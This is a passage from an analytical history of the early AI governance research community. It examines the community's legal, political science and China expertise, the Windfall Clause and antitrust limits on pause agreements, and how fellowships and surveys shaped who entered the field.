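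Some of this expertise did reach AI governance. By 2019 Kemp was writing with Peter Cihon and Matthijs Maas of GovAI's network about whether the world needs one central body to govern AI. They drew on the history of other international regimes, work that suits a specialist in climate negotiations. A centre that studies several risks may have an advantage here, because it can hire people to work on one risk and later apply their knowledge to another.

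CSER hired across disciplines, including ecology and law, but like FHI it found some of its money and audience in effective altruism. In June 2018 two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, met donors in San Francisco and led workshops at the movement's main conference.

CSET is the least likely of these institutions to fit the claim. Matheny, its director, had a background in intelligence, and its early publications covered subjects such as the immigration of AI specialists, the semiconductor workforce and the data available to armed forces. Officials were already asking practical questions about these subjects, and answering them takes knowledge of visa rules or chip factories. No full count of CSET's first staff by degree exists, so this judgement depends on its director's career and its publications.

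Flynn's career illustrates the difference between the two employers. He had a law degree from Yale and had worked for public interest organisations in Kenya, Liberia, Timor-Leste, India and several other countries. At FHI he started with low-level office tasks and later became a recruiter and manager. At CSET he became a research fellow in national security and technology law. He had the same legal qualifications in both jobs, but law was part of the job description only at CSET. This suggests that any count of degrees, including the one above, may credit an employer with expertise it hardly used.

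CSET, a Washington institute with a different professional profile, still hired some of its staff from the same small network. By 2020 Flynn, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner were all working there while GovAI listed them as affiliates. A fourth CSET researcher, Roxanne Heston, had appeared in the 2017 photograph of Dafoe's team. CSET's founding grant was large enough to employ dozens of people, so these four colleagues with Oxford connections are weak evidence of what the whole staff was like.

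## Legal expertise: what was missing and how it arrived

The early community had a lawyer, Carrick Flynn, before it had much legal work. How much that shortage mattered depends on how many of the community's questions were legal.

A researcher might recommend that the US government be able to halt a dangerous AI system, but a US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts also expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance. An emergency shutdown might also count as a "taking" of private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Eight legal scholars included the major questions doctrine and takings among dozens of open questions in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). They also asked who should be liable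 when an AI system with no human user causes harm, and whether companies that agreed to pause development would break antitrust law.

Promises also raise legal questions. A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, and courts will not usually enforce a company's public pledge unless it meets the requirements of a contract. It takes a lawyer to work out who could sue if the company broke its pledge, and for how much.

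### A promise to share extreme profits

The Windfall Clause was an early proposal that depended on such a promise. AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. The phrase comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, recalled in Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that people at FHI liked the idea but had done little with it because of legal uncertainties. The main one was whether directors who gave away so much money would breach their fiduciary duty to act in the company's best interests.

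O'Keefe took up the question as an intern in the summer of 2018, a year before he graduated from Harvard Law School, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*. The idea had been published in 2014, so about four years passed before a law student examined it. This delay is good evidence that a shortage of legal work held the field back.

Flynn became one of the proposal's six authors, along with Peter Cihon, Jade Leung, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. They published a conference paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and then a longer report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). In the conference paper, they suggested a scale that works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The slices are set as shares of gross world product, the world economy's total output. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy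 produces $268 trillion.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate owed on that slice | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profits do not reach this slice |

The company would owe about $488 billion a year. But if it had a 1 per cent chance of ever earning such profits, the expected cost in 2019 would be about $650 million, after discounting for the long wait. That is roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

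The legal argument depends on this difference between possible and expected cost. American courts usually defer to directors' business judgement, and they have upheld gifts to charity on the theory that donations benefit the company. They also judge a decision by what directors could know at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. He made $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, which would have been an absurd salary in 2005, but the options were reasonable pay when granted.

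This is a good argument that a company may make the promise, but it is harder to show that anyone could enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms might find loopholes or refuse to pay. They thought careful drafting could solve part of the problem, but the clause alone probably could not stop a firm from deliberately breaking its commitments. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, explains why drafting may not be enough. For a company close to a breakthrough, it would usually be cheaper to break the promise and risk paying damages than to keep it and certainly pay.

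Damages might be low because English courts ignore losses that are only "remote speculation", and a judge could easily view the claim that a company is about to earn 1 per cent of the world's output that way. The court could instead order the company to perform the contract, but not if the other side had given nothing in return. It also would not do so if that forced the company to break a contract with someone who had bought the technology in good faith, so a company could avoid such an order by selling its technology for a lump sum before the windfall arrived. The student suggested letting a panel of experts value the loss, or having the company promise a special class of shares, since courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique. Neither remedy was foolproof, and the student recommended paying an experienced barrister for an opinion.

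The proposal seems to have been stronger in law than in economics, so economists might have helped even more than barristers. In the discussion under *FHI Report*, the proposal's announcement to effective altruists, a former equity analyst objected that the clause would discourage investment. By the analyst's rough calculation, a project with a 20 per cent return might yield only 5 per cent after corporate tax and the clause's top rate, too little to attract investors. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this drawback. He added that he was not an economist and had not known of some of the research the analyst cited.

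The Windfall Clause still had some influence, since GovAI credits it with inspiring the Partnership on AI's work on shared prosperity. Another commenter suggested that rival companies could all sign, which would give each company's shareholders some protection if a competitor won. O'Keefe replied that this might cause antitrust problems, a subject he was already writing about.

### The antitrust papers of 2020

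The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se" and will not consider any justification for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. An agreement between AI companies to hold back a dangerous system could fall under either test, and would almost certainly be illegal under the first.

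*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021), first circulated in July 2020, looked for a way to have self-regulation judged by the second test. The main obstacle was a 1978 Supreme Court case about a ban on competitive bidding by professional engineers. The engineers argued that price competition led to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied that exempting potentially dangerous goods from the Sherman Act would amount to repealing it. O'Keefe thanked Flynn, who had legal training, for suggesting that he quote this passage, which is very damaging to O'Keefe's own idea.

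O'Keefe's solution was a professional code of ethics that forbids engineers from building unsafe AI, much as medical codes forbid unscientific treatments. In 1999 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to dentists' restrictions on advertising, partly because patients know much less than dentists about the service. AI engineers likewise know more than their clients about whether a system is safe. But under that precedent only benefits to customers count, and the main reason to want such an agreement is to protect everyone else. O'Keefe claimed only that the argument was plausible enough to put to a court.

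O'Keefe's other paper that year, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, examined twelve American cases, beginning with German sabotage in the First World War. He wanted to know whether officials might threaten an AI company with an antitrust suit to get something unrelated, such as help with military work. He found only one similar case, from 1953, and it was a doubtful fit. The government had begun to prosecute the United Fruit Company for economic reasons, suspended the case for diplomatic ones, and resumed it when it became useful to appear unfriendly to the company. O'Keefe warned that he was not a historian and that twelve cases could not support firm conclusions.

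The early community had some legal expertise, but not much. GovAI's report for 2020 lists four mainly legal works, and O'Keefe wrote or co-wrote three of them. The fourth was a preliminary paper by Nathan Calvin and Leung on how companies use intellectual property. O'Keefe had graduated the year before and worked at OpenAI, with GovAI as a secondary affiliation. In his footnotes, he mentions a few other people working on antitrust and AI, including Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who were writing about EU competition law.

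The range of subjects was also narrow. None of the research papers on the list is mainly about the powers of a regulator or liability for harm, though GovAI sent the European Commission comments on the EU's AI strategy. The legal work concerned what companies might promise or agree among themselves. That suited people who worried about races between developers and had little hope of early legislation, but it left out much of what a government would need to know before acting.

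### From a student group to an institute

The first organisation devoted to filling the gap, the Legal Priorities Project, came from within effective altruism. *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* (Schuett, 2020) traces the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. By its public launch on 30 August 2020, the project had received two rounds of funding from Ben Delo and held its first summer research fellowship. Its founders wanted to find out which problems legal scholars should work on to do the most good. Longtermism influenced their answer, and AI was one of four priorities, alongside synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions.

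The new project gave the field more lawyers without necessarily making it more varied in outlook. Its launch post described the core team as "mission-aligned". When a reader suggested recruiting the many law graduates whose firms had postponed their start dates because of the pandemic, the project replied that it was limiting its search for collaborators while it built a reputation for good work. This was reasonable for a new organisation, but it also kept the group of collaborators small.

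The project later decided to work only on AI and became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry shows that it was using the new name by August 2024. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the institute's origins to Harvard Law School in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project with help from O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. This account does not mention the effective altruism group. Winter, now an assistant professor of law at Cambridge, directs LawAI, and O'Keefe leads its research. The institute's three teams cover American law and policy, EU law, and longer-term questions.

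LawAI's *Team* page listed 33 people in 2026. Thirteen were resident research fellows or scholars, more than the nine researchers GovAI had in all disciplines at the end of 2020. Four others were professors with visiting or non-resident posts. LawAI also runs seasonal research fellowships for students and established lawyers, and in 2026 it advertised its first two-year fellowship for people who want to become American law professors, with a salary of $130,000. According to LawAI's *Academic Fellowship* page, fellows may reach any conclusions, including ones critical of LawAI and its funders. But LawAI expects AI to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it considers whether applicants' research interests are relevant to changes of that size. A lawyer who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could apply, but would probably find it harder to get in.

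### Law professors join in

A second group of lawyers entered the field through American law schools. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. That meeting led to the list of open questions by Arbel and colleagues, who used the list to introduce a new Center for Law & AI Risk and invite other scholars to join. Three of the eight authors, Peter Salib, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma, later became visiting fellows at LawAI, so the two groups soon overlapped.

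These scholars wrote that legal work on AI safety was only beginning, and acknowledged that many colleagues were already doing it. They did not accuse earlier researchers of ignoring administrative or constitutional law. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, argues more bluntly that commentary on AI governance has given too little thought to how to design a regulator. It proposes an industry body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says that AI alignment has "generally overlooked" law. This criticism is mainly about how developers decide what AI systems should do, so it is only indirect evidence about governance research.

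Flynn argued in 2017 that there was little point in designing a regulator before anyone knew what it should regulate, which partly excuses the gap in legal expertise. The argument was reasonable when few governments were planning to regulate advanced AI, but by 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act and the gap was harder to excuse. Lawyers have since begun to fill it. LawAI's *Prof Christoph Winter* page lists a 2024 article on the legal definition of a "frontier model" and a 2025 article on compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Winter also served as a legal adviser on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In an advertisement for research fellows, LawAI offers higher pay to exceptional candidates, such as those with over a decade of experience in federal agencies or in research on administrative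 law.

Antitrust has also become a practical problem. In 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that a court might treat such a pause as an illegal limit on output, and relied on the same 1978 engineering case that O'Keefe had discussed six years earlier. Companies would need firm commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another, but these would also help prove that they had made an agreement. Each company could more safely sign a separate contract with an auditor who tests models and triggers pauses, though even that carries some risk. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require pauses, because companies would then be obeying a statute rather than conspiring.

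Researchers have also recently considered whether AI systems themselves should obey the law. Winter's page lists a May 2025 article on "law-following AI", AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking they have no laws to break. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could design a system to behave as if the law applied to it. For example, a system that markets a product would avoid claims that would be fraudulent if a human made them.

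Their survey has 17 authors from universities and research institutes in several countries. They include O'Keefe and the legal scholars Noah Feldman and Gillian Hadfield, who had both taken part in a 2020 GovAI webinar on Facebook's oversight board.

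## Political science and regional knowledge: what was missing and how it arrived

Critics who say the early community lacked political science tend to conflate two fields. Most of GovAI's political scientists specialised in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. The other field is domestic politics, which covers how legislatures pass laws, how agencies carry them out, and how parties, interest groups and social movements get what they want.

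### Thirty works, sorted by subject

GovAI's annual reports for 2018 to 2020 list 30 different reports, papers, chapters and theses by its team and their co-authors. The table sorts them by main subject and by the year GovAI first listed them. It leaves out op-eds, blog posts, syllabuses and affiliates' publications, which GovAI listed separately.

| Main subject | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
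| International relations and security | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| China's AI policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Domestic politics and public opinion | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Law | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term risk and how to think about it | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| How people develop, publish and misuse AI and other technologies | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 11 | 30 |

International relations was represented from the start, but depended heavily on Dafoe, who co-wrote five of the seven works. In one of them, he and Ding asked what makes an asset "strategic", or important enough for a country's leaders to attend to. They hoped a clearer answer would steer governments away from needlessly hostile industrial policies. Three of Dafoe's five papers were research on conflict between states, with no particular connection to AI. Peter Cihon wrote or co-wrote the remaining two of the seven, on international technical standards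 and on whether the world needs a central body for AI.

Only two of the 30 works deal with domestic politics. One reports a survey in which Baobao Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about AI, including how much they trusted various organisations to develop and regulate it. The other is Jade Leung's thesis on who controls new technologies. GovAI seems to have had the thesis in mind when it listed "domestic politics" among its topics for 2019. Judging by GovAI's descriptions, none of the 30 works is mainly about a legislature, a party, a lobby or a social movement.

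Some works could go in another row, but the gap between the international and domestic rows would remain under any reasonable sorting. Moving a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which deals with security threats, would raise international relations to eight. Counting op-eds would add Zhang's Brookings report on public opinion and regulation to the domestic row, but it would add more works to the international row. The table suggests that the early work was most philosophical in 2018, when more than half of it concerned long-term risk in general. GovAI listed no new work of that kind in 2020.

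### The questions Dafoe left open

There was little work on domestic politics, even though Dafoe had raised the subject in his 2018 agenda. He asked how AI might change forms of government, and suggested looking at who controls wealth and at technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Dictators, for instance, have historically needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons might remove that check. He also asked whether regulating AI would become an issue in election campaigns.

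Dafoe thought public opinion could lead governments to adopt policies their leaders did not want. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans the launch was unimportant. Within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy anyway. Dafoe wanted researchers to anticipate similar reactions to AI.

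Dafoe's research agenda has no section on legislatures, parties or lobbying. On inequality and government, it does little more than recommend a review of the large existing literature. Dafoe considered domestic questions generally less relevant if AI with human-level general abilities arrived within ten years. This is debatable because, although domestic politics may change slowly, governments would have to respond to the early arrival of advanced AI with their existing legislatures and agencies, which makes understanding them more urgent.

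He treated international politics in much more detail. He described four possible international agencies, each stronger than the last:

- one that sets safety standards
- one that also checks compliance and authorises sanctions
- one that can enforce the rules itself
- one that controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on it

He also listed conditions that make cooperation between states more likely. AI seemed less promising than other technologies on several of them, including whether states could agree on terms and check that others kept to them. None of the conditions concerns ratification at home, although the US Senate has rejected treaties that American presidents negotiated.

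Dafoe wrote that political scientists had long studied how to design institutions, and that his colleagues should learn from them and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He said that applying their work to AI had been neglected.

It is harder to show that the gap led to bad advice. One possible case is a 2019 op-ed in which Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued from history that export controls are a poor tool for technologies like AI unless governments use them carefully. American officials have used trade restrictions anyway, and 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* names Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai among the affected companies. This does not make the op-ed wrong, because governments often adopt policies that work badly. But a specialist in American politics might have explained why officials wanted the controls and how likely they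 were to listen.

Nobody seems to have identified a GovAI proposal from these years that failed because its authors misunderstood a legislature or an agency. This is weak reassurance, because few proposals got far enough to fail in that way. The evidence suggests that a question was neglected, but it doesn't show whether the neglect did any damage.

### How far the field relied on Jeffrey Ding

China's government published a national AI plan in July 2017, and many Western commentators took it as proof that a united China was racing ahead. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) tested that view against Chinese policy documents, many of which he translated himself, and against conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

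Ding found that local governments and companies had made AI plans before the national one appeared. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. He also found that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments pursued their own interests under the central government's guidance, a kind of bureaucratic politics that GovAI hardly studied in Western countries. He reported that Chinese discussion of AI safety was growing, and cited a book by the research institute of the technology company Tencent that called for strong regulation. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such calls.

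To check whether China was winning, Ding built an index of four things that drive AI development: chips, data, research and the commercial AI sector. He used proxy measures to estimate each country's share of the world total for each driver, and combined the shares into a score out of 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which some people considered decisive. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. He called the index a first estimate and warned that he could use only measures with reliable figures for both countries.

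This work bore directly on the field's greatest fear, an AI race. American officials have more reason to race if they believe that China is united and already ahead, and Dafoe thought a race would tempt developers to neglect safety. If the field had accepted this common view of China, its advice could have made a race more likely. Ding's report is good evidence that regional knowledge changed what the field could say, and that GovAI had some of that knowledge by March 2018.

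Very few people at GovAI could supply this knowledge, though. Ding wrote both works in the table's China row. He also ran ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI that had over 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. He and Helen Toner testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI that year. In 2020 he compiled a syllabus on AI and China with Fischer, Brian Tse and Chris Byrd, according to GovAI. Ding, Toner, Tse, Fischer and Remco Zwetsloot did nearly all the China work that GovAI reported in these years.

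With so few specialists, mistakes would have been hard to catch. Most readers could not have checked Ding's translations, though there is no sign that he misled them. He rewrote significant parts of his report after comments from Danit Gal, but at least nine of the 15 other people he thanked for comments belonged, then or later, to GovAI's team or network.

### China specialists who also knew the movement

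80,000 Hours had noticed the shortage by February 2018, when it first published a career guide for China specialists. According to the current version, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, few effective altruists knew much about China, and the movement's organisations struggled to find people who understood both China and effective altruism. The guide suggested that the movement needed at least ten specialists within a few years, about four of them working on AI. Each would need to have spent at least three years living in China or studying the relevant subjects.

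Universities and foreign ministries already had many more than ten people who met the second half of that description, but the guide called for specialists who also shared the movement's approach and had its trust. It warned that organisations would struggle to use the judgement of a China expert who could not "speak the language of effective altruism". By that standard, hiring a professor of Chinese politics with no interest in the movement would not have reduced the shortage.

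80,000 Hours justified the requirement on the grounds that people in foreign policy often put their own country's interest first, while effective altruists try to help everyone equally. That is a fair reason to want some specialists from within the movement, but it doesn't explain why outside experts should be difficult to use. Someone who disagrees with an organisation about ethics can still teach it how a Chinese ministry works. In this case, the community's social closeness probably made a gap in its expertise worse.

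The same guide describes a mistake caused by knowing too little about China. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the Chinese government might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game. 80,000 Hours concluded that the movement should avoid mass outreach in China and build a few strong relationships with experts there. The mistake concerned how to describe the movement, so it does not show that anyone made a bad proposal for governing AI.

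There were still few specialists three years later. In its newer guide, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 100 people worldwide were working full-time in 2021 on cooperation between China and the West over AI safety and governance. It reached this figure by multiplying two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people worked in AI governance and that fewer than 10 per cent of them worked on this problem.

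Narrow recruitment cannot explain the whole shortage. Toner has suggested that spending long periods in China, or having close contact with Chinese citizens, could make it harder to get a US security clearance. The experience that makes someone a China specialist may therefore keep them out of some of the jobs where they would be most useful.

Much of the expertise has since come from outside the original institutes. The newer guide, which 80,000 Hours last updated in 2026, recommends older think tanks such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment alongside CSET and GovAI. It recommends translation projects at CSET and Stanford as well as Ding's newsletter, and lists eight Chinese think tanks and university centres that work on AI governance. For think-tank jobs in Britain and America, it recommends Mandarin and a degree in international relations, China studies or security. Involvement in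 effective altruism is now one suggestion among many.

### Europe, India, Africa and Latin America

The field knew more about Europe than about any region except the United States and China. Dafoe spoke at a European Parliament hearing in 2018, and several affiliates worked at European institutions or on European politics. GovAI's 2020 recommendations to the European Commission mainly covered how to make AI trustworthy. But none of the 30 works is mainly about how the EU makes or enforces laws. Nobody seems to have shown that the recommendations were mistaken.

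None of the 30 works is mainly about India, Africa or Latin America either. Dafoe had raised questions that needed knowledge of those regions. He wrote that countries without AI industries feared being shut out of the most profitable part of the world economy, and asked what different publics and cultures wanted from AI. But his examples of how countries might respond came mostly from Canada, Europe, China and the United States, and the large public survey that followed covered Americans.

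GovAI made no proposals specifically for these regions, so there is little to test for error. In its global proposals, such as the Windfall Clause, it could easily have misjudged what governments in Africa or Latin America would accept, but there is no documented case of this. However, researchers who wanted AI to benefit everyone had consulted very few people about what they wanted.

### A count of the wider field

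The best figures on who writes about such risks, and where, come from *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a review by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) that covered pandemics, climate change, food shortages and other possible disasters as well as AI. In July 2024 the reviewers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and found 3,437 documents. They used software to group documents that cited the same works, then read titles and abstracts and discarded groups about something else, such as risks to a single patient. They kept 1,105 documents in ten groups.

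About a quarter of each year's publications were on AI. The ten groups drew on disciplines including philosophy, economics, agriculture and climate modelling, far more variety than critics of the early AI governance community describe. The governance group's share shrank over time, and its most common theme was geoengineering, meaning deliberate interventions to cool the planet.

Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60 per cent of the publications, and very few authors worked outside rich OECD countries. About 75 per cent of authors were men, judging by their first names, as were all ten of the most prolific. Jehn and colleagues point out that the main institutes are in the United States and Britain, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to start working on these risks. They recommend research centres in other regions and more use of international relations theory.

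The review probably undercounts political science. The reviewers found no documents that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a catastrophic risk, although GovAI had worked on the causes of such conflict for years. A paper on the balance between attack and defence might not contain either search phrase. The reviewers also grouped documents by what they cited, so their figures do not measure how many authors had trained in politics.

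The geographical figures are consistent with the lack of work on Africa and Latin America, but they record where authors worked, which is a poor guide to what they knew. Ding wrote his report on China at Oxford, so a count of this kind would list it under Britain.

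## How fellowships and courses became the usual way in, 2018 to 2022

In 2017 people mostly got into AI governance by emailing someone at FHI or meeting them at a conference. By early 2022 a newcomer could instead apply to courses and fellowships. They might join an effective altruism group at university, read 80,000 Hours' career advice, take an online reading course, spend a summer on a research fellowship and then apply for a first research post. Newcomers didn't have to go through every stage, and there seems to be no count of how many governance researchers did.

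### From student group to first job

Student groups were often the first step. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and conferences, funded 20 groups in 2020, with new grants for those at Cambridge, Harvard, Yale and MIT among others, according to Dalton (2020) in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*. Many groups ran introductory courses of about eight weeks, which they called fellowships. CEA also gave extra help to 19 university groups, which it chose mainly because their universities had produced highly influential people, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists.

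80,000 Hours supplied the career advice through a free website, which anyone could read without being selected. Respondents to the *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of effective altruists by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, most often named personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups as the largest influences on their ability to do good.

The next stage was an online reading course, which EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, ran in the summer of 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism had found the group its full-time organiser, Dewi Erwan, through a grant round. Participants read for around two hours a week and met weekly in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. The seven-week course was mainly about technical AI safety, but the organisers put together a short list of governance readings to replace the last three weeks for people who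 wanted them. Only three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance. A separate 11-week governance course followed in early 2022.

EA Cambridge advertised the summer course through AI safety mailing lists and effective altruism groups, and accepted people who fitted its target audience until it ran out of facilitators. Erwan later wrote that vague questions on the application form had led to inconsistent decisions and that the group had probably rejected good candidates who wrote short answers.

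Summer fellowships were much harder to get. GovAI, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, launched its fellowship in 2019 and took five people. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started a six-week summer fellowship in 2020, with its junior researchers as mentors. Applicants needed an aptitude for independent research, clear writing, relevant knowledge and an understanding of FHI's work, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page. By 2022 GovAI's fellows had three months to complete a project, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes them as coming from a variety of disciplines. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy also began to support a fellowship in Cambridge for students researching existential risks, and it later gave the fellowship's successor £815,760.

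People seeking a first research post could apply to FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in October 2018. Scholars received a salary for two years and chose most of their own projects, some of which were on AI governance. Open Philanthropy gave about £1.3 million for future scholars in May 2020, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. Applicants sent a CV, a covering letter, the names of two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The best applicants then did a trial task and an interview.

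| Programme | Applicants | Places taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge reading course, 2021 | 258 or 268 (the organisers give both) | 168 | About 64% |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9% |
| Research Scholars, first group | About 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Research Scholars, second group | About 250 | 10 | 4% |
| GovAI fellowship, 2019 | Over 250 | 5 | Under 2% |

When a programme takes one applicant in 25, it probably turns away many who could do the work, so the selectors' tastes matter a lot. But the selectors did not choose only people they knew. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the project manager recalled, without checking the records, that just under half of the successful applicants had been strangers to everyone on the selection committee. The manager had spoken only once with about half of the others. One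 of the nine original scholars had already worked at another effective altruist organisation for two years, but knew none of the other eight well and had never heard of four of them.

Research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute often moved on to related institutes. Among the first ten to leave, Ashwin Acharya went to CSET and Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*.

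Open Philanthropy offered a different first job in Washington through its Technology Policy Fellowship, which trained people in policy and then placed them full-time with organisations working on AI or biosecurity. It spent about $2.9 million on the 2022 group. One host was the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an established think tank with no roots in effective altruism, so fellows there could learn from colleagues from outside the movement.

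### The pool of effective altruists

Many of these programmes advertised to effective altruists, so the movement's makeup affected who applied. The main evidence about its makeup is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire distributed through the movement's newsletters, websites and mailing lists. In 2019, 2,987 people answered it (Dullaghan 2019, *EA Survey 2019 Series*). The analysts kept 2,513 responses after cleaning the data and removing anyone who did not accept the movement's basic ideas, could not even loosely be called an effective altruist, or admitted to answering insincerely.

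Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the analysts can't draw a random sample or check how well their respondents represent the rest. Subscribers to the movement's newsletters are more likely to see the survey, and people with little involvement are probably less likely to fill it in. How people reach the survey can also change the results. In 2020, 12.8 per cent of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, but this fell to around 8 per cent when the analysts left out people who had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours.

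With that caution, the respondents were young, with a median age of 25 in 2014, 27 in 2020 and 31 in 2024. Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that the median age at which people got involved was 24, and the 2024 survey gave the same figure. That is a little older than most undergraduates, and many people must therefore have joined after their first degree.

In 2019, a fifth of the survey respondents who named their undergraduate university had gone to one of the world's top 20. In 2024, when the question covered every university attended, about 30 per cent named one in the top 25. Among respondents to the 2020 survey who lived in the United States, 11.5 per cent were in the first generation of their family to go to university, whereas about a third of all American students in 2011 and 2012 had parents who had not attended college. Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons are difficult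 because the share of first-generation students has been falling.

The analysts put the share of White respondents at 88.5 per cent in 2017 and 75 per cent in 2024. The figure depends partly on how they count people who chose several categories. In 2020, about 83 per cent chose White, but 76 per cent chose only White.

In 2019 the respondents' most common subjects were computer science and mathematics, with economics third and philosophy fifth, which does not fit the critics' description of a community trained in philosophy and economics. Philosophy had been third in 2018, but only one response ahead of economics, so the change in order means little. If governance programmes drew evenly on this pool, they would have found more people from computer science and mathematics than from philosophy. One research scholar at FHI felt isolated as one of the few philosophers there.

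### How people working on long-term risks got there

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 of people who worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. This group probably resembled the governance researchers more than the movement as a whole did. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had drawn them in and helped them, so that it could make better grants.

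The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, applied AI work and biosecurity to suggest people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. It preferred people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Rose reports that 217 of the 242 people invited replied. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

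Open Philanthropy found that 44 per cent of its respondents had been undergraduates at one of 15 top universities, compared with roughly 15 per cent of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, which covered the wider movement. Including graduate study raised the figure to 61 per cent. About 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, excluding economics, and 39 per cent had or were pursuing a doctorate.

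Most respondents had first met the ideas on their own. Open Philanthropy reported that Rose read their accounts and judged that another person had played some part in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36 per cent. The others had found a website, book or blog, or taken a class. No more than two respondents named the same person as the source. The median age at this first encounter was 20, and respondents came to an adviser's attention about two to four years later.

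Personal contact seems to have mattered more after that. Respondents listed the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Some answers were general, such as a supportive family. Among the answers that named specific people, organisations, writings or groups linked to effective altruism and related communities, organisations received about 40 per cent of the credit and individuals about 30 per cent.

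Respondents also rated 34 influences on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot. Rose turned the ratings into points and calculated a separate total for each local group. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 44 per cent of the points for the 66 groups that respondents mentioned. Their share rose to 53 per cent when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the people whose careers it considered most valuable. Some groups at other universities had only started in 2016 or later, so they had less time to influence anyone. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they praised.

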